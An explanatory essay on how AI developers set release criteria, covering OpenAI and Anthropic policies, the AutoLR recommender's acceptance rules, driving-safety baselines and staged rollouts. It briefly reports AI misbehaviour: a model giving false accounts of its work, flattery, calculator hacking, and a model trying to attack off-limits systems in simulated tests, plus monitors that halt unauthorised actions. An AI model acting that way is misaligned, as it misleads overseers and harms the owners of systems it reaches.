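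After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that a model's ordinary behaviour could block its release, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave false accounts of its work. But OpenAI hasn't published how much dishonesty or flattery would block a release, so outsiders can't predict whether it will stop the next model with a similar fault. Anthropic considers deception under its sabotage threshold, but only as part of the case that a model won't cause a global catastrophe. A chatbot that harmlessly flattered some users and gave others bad advice could satisfy every part of that case.

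### A recommender that may not get worse

Recommendation systems have criteria that a computer can apply. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes software that improves the recommendations in DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. Language models read research, debate ideas and write the code for each proposed change. Conventional software then runs the training and selects which changes to keep.

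The software first checks the metrics that engineers have chosen to protect. If higher values of a protected metric $m_k$ are better, a change must satisfy

$$m_k(\text{new}) - m_k(\text{current}) \ge -\varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the permitted loss. A breach means rejection, however much the change improves other results. If no metric falls too far, the decision depends on a score that combines offline measures of clicks and watch time. A large enough gain makes the change part of the working version, against which the software judges all later changes. A smaller gain puts it aside as a candidate for human review.

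| Outcome of completed evaluations | Standard feed | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the working version | 3.82% | 5.03% |
| Set aside as a candidate | 12.58% | 7.35% |
| Neither | 83.60% | 87.62% |

Of 1,586 completed evaluations, about 70 led to a change in the working version and another 160 produced a candidate that was set aside. Engineers choose which candidates go to an A/B test, and people then decide in a launch review whether to release them to all users. Nine launch reviews recorded gains. The largest gain on any of the three headline measures was a 2.16% rise in valid content views.

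The share of proposals that reached users is unknown, because the records don't link the nine launches to particular evaluations. They also don't show how many candidates failed their A/B tests. The protected metrics blocked some changes with good scores, but detailed records exist for only part of the standard feed. All three headline measures in the launch reviews measured engagement, so the gains don't show that users were better served.

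The software accepted changes on the basis of a single run. It had an option to raise the required gain to allow for noise, but this was switched off. If noise in the measured gain had a standard deviation of half the required gain, a useless change would pass 2.3% of the time. At that rate, 1,586 useless changes would produce about 36 false successes, half the number of changes the software accepted. Nobody measured the actual noise, so the true share of false successes could be much lower or higher.

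A false success also becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons, as in Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops. Zhang and colleagues at NetEase call this the "KEEP ratchet". They recommend that the software repeat a promising test before changing the baseline, but haven't tested this.

The protected metrics can also decline gradually, even if every change passes. If each change is allowed to reduce clicks by up to 0.5%, thirty changes (about the number AutoLR accepted in the standard feed) would reduce clicks by 14% if each used the full allowance. Comparing each new version with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline.

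Judging a new version against the previous one also builds any faults of the previous one into the standard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in more than half of OpenAI's simulated tests, so a model could do better than Sol and still try such attacks often. Astra's rate of zero is much stronger evidence, with or without the comparison.

### Driving and the human baseline

Regulators can compare automated vehicles with human drivers, whose crashes governments count, but chatbot developers mostly lack such a baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined the UN's Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk.

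The comparison has to specify driving conditions, because a car that drives only in dry weather on wide roads should crash less often than the average driver, who also has to cope with snow. The EU rules therefore tie the criteria to a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. The review found no such reference in the UN regulation. It also found that the rules don't make clear how to account for anything beyond overall accident statistics.

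Those statistics can hide who gets hurt. Suppose that human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while an automated system driving the same distance injures 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 30%, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the car, rise by 50%.

Comparing rates of rare crashes also takes a long time. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an automated system would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If the software had a major update partway through, it would be unclear how many of the earlier miles still counted. Companies therefore need evidence from simulations, test tracks and less serious crashes, and somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough.

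The robotaxi company Waymo approves a system through a readiness review. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company bases approval on performance metrics and then monitors whether the system meets them on the road. It commits to deploying in new environments and operating conditions only when its methods indicate that the system is ready.

This commitment is easier for a self-driving car company to keep than for a chatbot developer. Waymo can decline to operate in a city with heavy snow, but a general chatbot may receive questions about anything from tax to medicine to a failing marriage. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to restrict particular functions, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities.

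### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a policy to a few users first, monitor the results, and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the developer can return everyone to the old version. This splits the release decision into several smaller ones, each based on more evidence than the last.

Take again the new version that seriously harms one in 5,000 of a service's 500 million users.

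| Share of users with the new version | Users | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 100% | 500 million | 100,000 |

If the company can recognise the problem from ten cases and halts a staged release at the first stage, it prevents almost all of the harm. But if the harm takes three months to appear and each stage lasts a week, every user will have the new version before the first case is found. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and the company has to be looking for that kind of harm.

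Starting with vetted users, as OpenAI did for Astra's strongest cyber functions, also reduces the danger of the first stage. If one person in 10,000 would use a model for cyberattacks, a random group of 50,000 would contain about five attackers, but a group of 1,000 vetted security researchers would probably contain none. However, a first stage without misuse then provides little evidence about what the public would do with the same functions.

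Staging works badly when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the company's first clear warning could be the disaster itself. Suppose each user adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. The first stage in the table would have a 95% chance of passing without one, and the second would have a 99% chance of causing one.

A rollback can't undo a cyberattack, make someone forget how to build a weapon, or recover stolen model weights. It also can't prevent harm that happens before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which occurred during an evaluation without any customer's involvement. For these dangers, companies have to apply the criteria before anyone gets access, including their own staff and their other AI systems.

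Monitoring can still limit some of the harm as it happens. OpenAI uses classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI says that these monitors can't replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger them.

Anthropic has also introduced staging inside the company: it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. According to Reuters, Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and the shorter period reflects investor pressure on AI companies. The 14-day wait is easy to check, but Anthropic chose it for itself and says only that it may lengthen the wait over time.

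### The dispute over who sets the bar

Developers have good reasons not to wait for perfect tests. Real use exposed the GPT-4o fault within days and showed that calculator hacking was far more common than OpenAI's simulation had predicted. Holding back a useful model also withholds its benefits, such as Astra's ability to help defenders find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. These are better reasons for a small, closely monitored release than for an immediate release to everyone.

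Critics object that the companies setting release criteria profit from passing them and can relax them when they become inconvenient. According to Fortune, OpenAI said before April 2025 that it would not release a model with more than "medium risk". Its revised framework allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and the company said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

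Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3 replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

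The first commitment may rarely require a long delay, since Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless rival releases it from the obligation. Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics, lists the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's caution. According to thezvi, Amodei replied with his own list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biological information.

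Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Amodei also argues that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, for example by attracting staff who care about safety, though he acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

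The argument works better for some risks than for others. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker with access to any one of them has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the risk stays at 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its model makes no difference, although the risk would disappear if all five withdrew theirs. This is a good reason for common rules, but it gives a single company little reason to withdraw its model.

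If each company has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own model, the total risk is about 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one company stops. Stopping alone therefore reduces the risk, unless it makes the others more reckless or deprives them of safety research they would have used. This makes the collective action problem a weaker reason to continue when the danger comes from a company's own training and internal use.

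Anthropic's policy partly protects against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small, and the board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. In April 2026, the company added that it might also pause in cases that its formal commitments don't cover. It did so in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that the company is sometimes willing to stop, but outsiders can rely less on a voluntary decision than on a commitment.

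Anthropic has also revised the policy often, publishing nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes reduced scrutiny, such as the July decision to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

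Outside checks are increasing. METR has assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommends steps similar to embedding independent evaluators. Amodei also wants laws that go further. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess the main risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement with a risk report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead.
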